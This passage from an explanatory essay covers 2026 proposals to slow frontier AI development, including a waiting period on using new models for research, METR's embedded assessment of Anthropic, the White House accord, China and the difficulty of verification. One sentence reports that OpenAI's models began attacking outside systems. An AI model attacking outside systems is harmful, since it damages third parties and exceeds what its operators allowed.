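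How much the wait slows progress depends heavily on its length. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If a company needs 90 days to build a model, and cannot start on the next one without the new model's help, that wait would stretch each cycle to between 150 and 180 days and slow progress by 40 to 50 per cent. A 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has chosen for itself, would slow it by only about 13 per cent. The real effect would probably be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

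In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In January he had been willing to consider a pause that everybody joined. He no longer presents a universal pause as desirable, though the two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since he may still think nobody could enforce one.

### What the companies did

Anthropic's AI development had become much faster in the year before Amodei asked everyone to slow down. METR's staff worked inside the company from mid-August to late October. On 5 November they reported that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation, and guessed that most of the acceleration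 came from using AI to build AI.

METR's estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the findings, gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

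These numbers show how hard it had been for outsiders to know what was happening. METR found that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The numbers do not show that Amodei broke his word, because METR's measurements covered a whole year, and less than seven weeks of its stay at the company came after his essay.

OpenAI acted before Anthropic. It paused work on its newest models twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also put off OpenAI's IPO, saying the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better while private.

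But OpenAI was still launching products and raising money. On 29 September, at its developer conference, it presented a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

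Anthropic went ahead with its flotation in November. In the prospectus, it set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Later that month it announced the most concrete restraint so far, along with Amodei's second essay. It would put off pre-training its next model, the first stage of training, from November until January at the earliest. Parekh lists its other steps:

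- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it immediately.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Dozens had already moved.
- Anthropic will keep its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.
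- It will not release new frontier models to the general public until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". He has a point, because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. But pre-training is only one part of the work, and the company's researchers can keep improving its existing models.

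Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks didn't matter. But if caution does not frighten shareholders, one of the main arguments against it is weaker.

### Competition law and the White House

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to delay their next models could look like an ordinary cartel, even if the companies said its purpose was safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety.

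A company can slow down alone, or copy a rival's safety practices, without asking anyone. It takes a legal risk only if it agrees on a schedule with its rivals. Hassabis's standards body could reduce this risk because a federally supervised organisation would coordinate the slowdown.

An agreement to slow down would require the government's help, and President Trump did not want a slowdown. According to Parekh, Washington responded to the September proposals by calling them a hoax. On 29 September Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils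 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord extended part of Amodei's plan to companies that had not volunteered for it, since all six signatories accepted outside evaluators in principle. Amodei called it "a start". But the accord's reported terms cover controls and audits, and a company could meet all of them while improving its models as fast as it liked.

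In June 2026, the US government issued an order that froze Anthropic's models, which showed that a state can hold back a model far more quickly than rivals can negotiate a treaty. But when a government freezes one company's models, its competitors gain an advantage. To slow frontier development, the government would have to issue the same order to every leading developer, and in September it chose a non-binding accord instead.

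### China and developers close behind

Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei himself treats America's lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down alone. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he writes, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down "will pull ahead".

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. By his own figures, an agreement among American companies could not safely provide all of that time. He would try to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Without a longer lead, the remaining time would require an agreement with China.

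China has reason to be wary of a speed limit, because one that applied equally to both countries would keep the United States ahead, much as the Baruch Plan would have preserved its lead in nuclear weapons. Amodei would also keep the export controls while the two governments negotiated. He may well be right that a slower race is safer for everybody, but a government that is behind could reasonably ask to catch up first. By November, diplomacy had produced at most a step towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

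The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people make too much of the objection about China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This seems right for a delay of weeks but less convincing for a delay of years.

Developers who publish their models' weights pose a different problem, because once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or make users wait 14 days before doing research with them. Hassabis would apply his tests to open and foreign models too, but the United States can stop a company from selling a model much more easily than it can stop people from downloading one.

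His definition of a frontier model also leaves a gap. The standards body would regularly update its thresholds as AI improved, and would exempt every model below them. A model that needed review in January might therefore be exempt by the next winter, and a follower could then publish an equally dangerous model without review. The body could close this gap by keeping fixed limits for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, even after most new models had passed them.

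### Checking without giving away secrets

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the first serious trial of embedded evaluation, and it found information missing from Anthropic's own public report. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence it could not publish.

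Anthropic's reason was that the information might speed up other developers. This is a good reason, but it makes checking much harder. To prove that a company has slowed down, an evaluator may have to explain what had made it fast, which its rivals would like to know. To avoid this, the same evaluators could work inside several companies and tell each one only whether the others are keeping their promises. METR is well placed to try this because it also works with OpenAI, but it has no similar position in China.

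A speed limit also requires an agreed way to measure speed. If equally reasonable methods give either 1.1 or 2.9 as the factor by which Anthropic has accelerated, a company accused of exceeding a limit could choose the method that put it under the limit. A waiting period is easier to check, because an evaluator with access to a company's computers can see whether anyone is using the new model for research. Even then, someone has to decide whether an experiment is safety work, which the 14-day rule allows, or capability work, which it forbids.

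### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president on AI, responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government if they meant what they said. Otherwise, he said, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to have rules written in the companies' favour.

Anthropic's November delay, which came eleven weeks later, partly answers this question. No law required it and, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. But the delay was short, and the company could end it at any time. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

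In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is sincere but should not be the one to decide. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that each of his proposals would benefit the company. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. A leading company has less to lose from a slower race than one trying to catch up, and Anthropic already does the testing it wants the law to require of others.

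Karpf's best argument is that evaluators invited in by a company lack the power of bank supervisors, who can do their job because the government put them inside the bank and can punish it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an outside evaluator with the same skills and a much lower salary will probably end up applying for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

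METR's report is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it published an unflattering finding about the company just before the biggest commercial event in its history. But the redactions support Karpf, because they show that Anthropic had the final say over what was published. His objection is weaker against Amodei's November principles than against the September proposal. Under the November principles, the law would require embedded evaluators, and the government or licensed testers could block a model. Karpf would presumably still object to letting Anthropic draft the rules.

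Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other direction. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to adopt its safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this but sees a serious drawback, since Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He considers even the industry's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can lead on safety without leading on capabilities, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic has to stay in front.

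Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies, were growing more critical of it. They and Sacks want opposite things, but both can reasonably ask why a company that thinks the danger is so great has paused the release for only six weeks.

### What binds anyone in December 2026

A few American rules already have legal force, but they mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of recommendations from June, notes that California and New York require frontier developers to test their models for serious dangers, publish summaries of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer can meet these requirements without delaying the training of its next model.

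| Measure | Who has accepted it | What happens if someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Frontier developers, by law | Legal penalties, but for failures of disclosure, not for going fast |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Nothing specified |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by invitation | The evaluators can say so, within limits on what they may publish |
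| Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training | Anthropic | Nothing, since it calls them experiments |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody yet | It is still a proposal |
| Amodei's five principles | Anthropic, in part | They are an outline for a law |
| A speed limit shared with China | Nobody | No agreement exists |

The next test will come soon. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If a rival releases a much better model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting while it falls behind.
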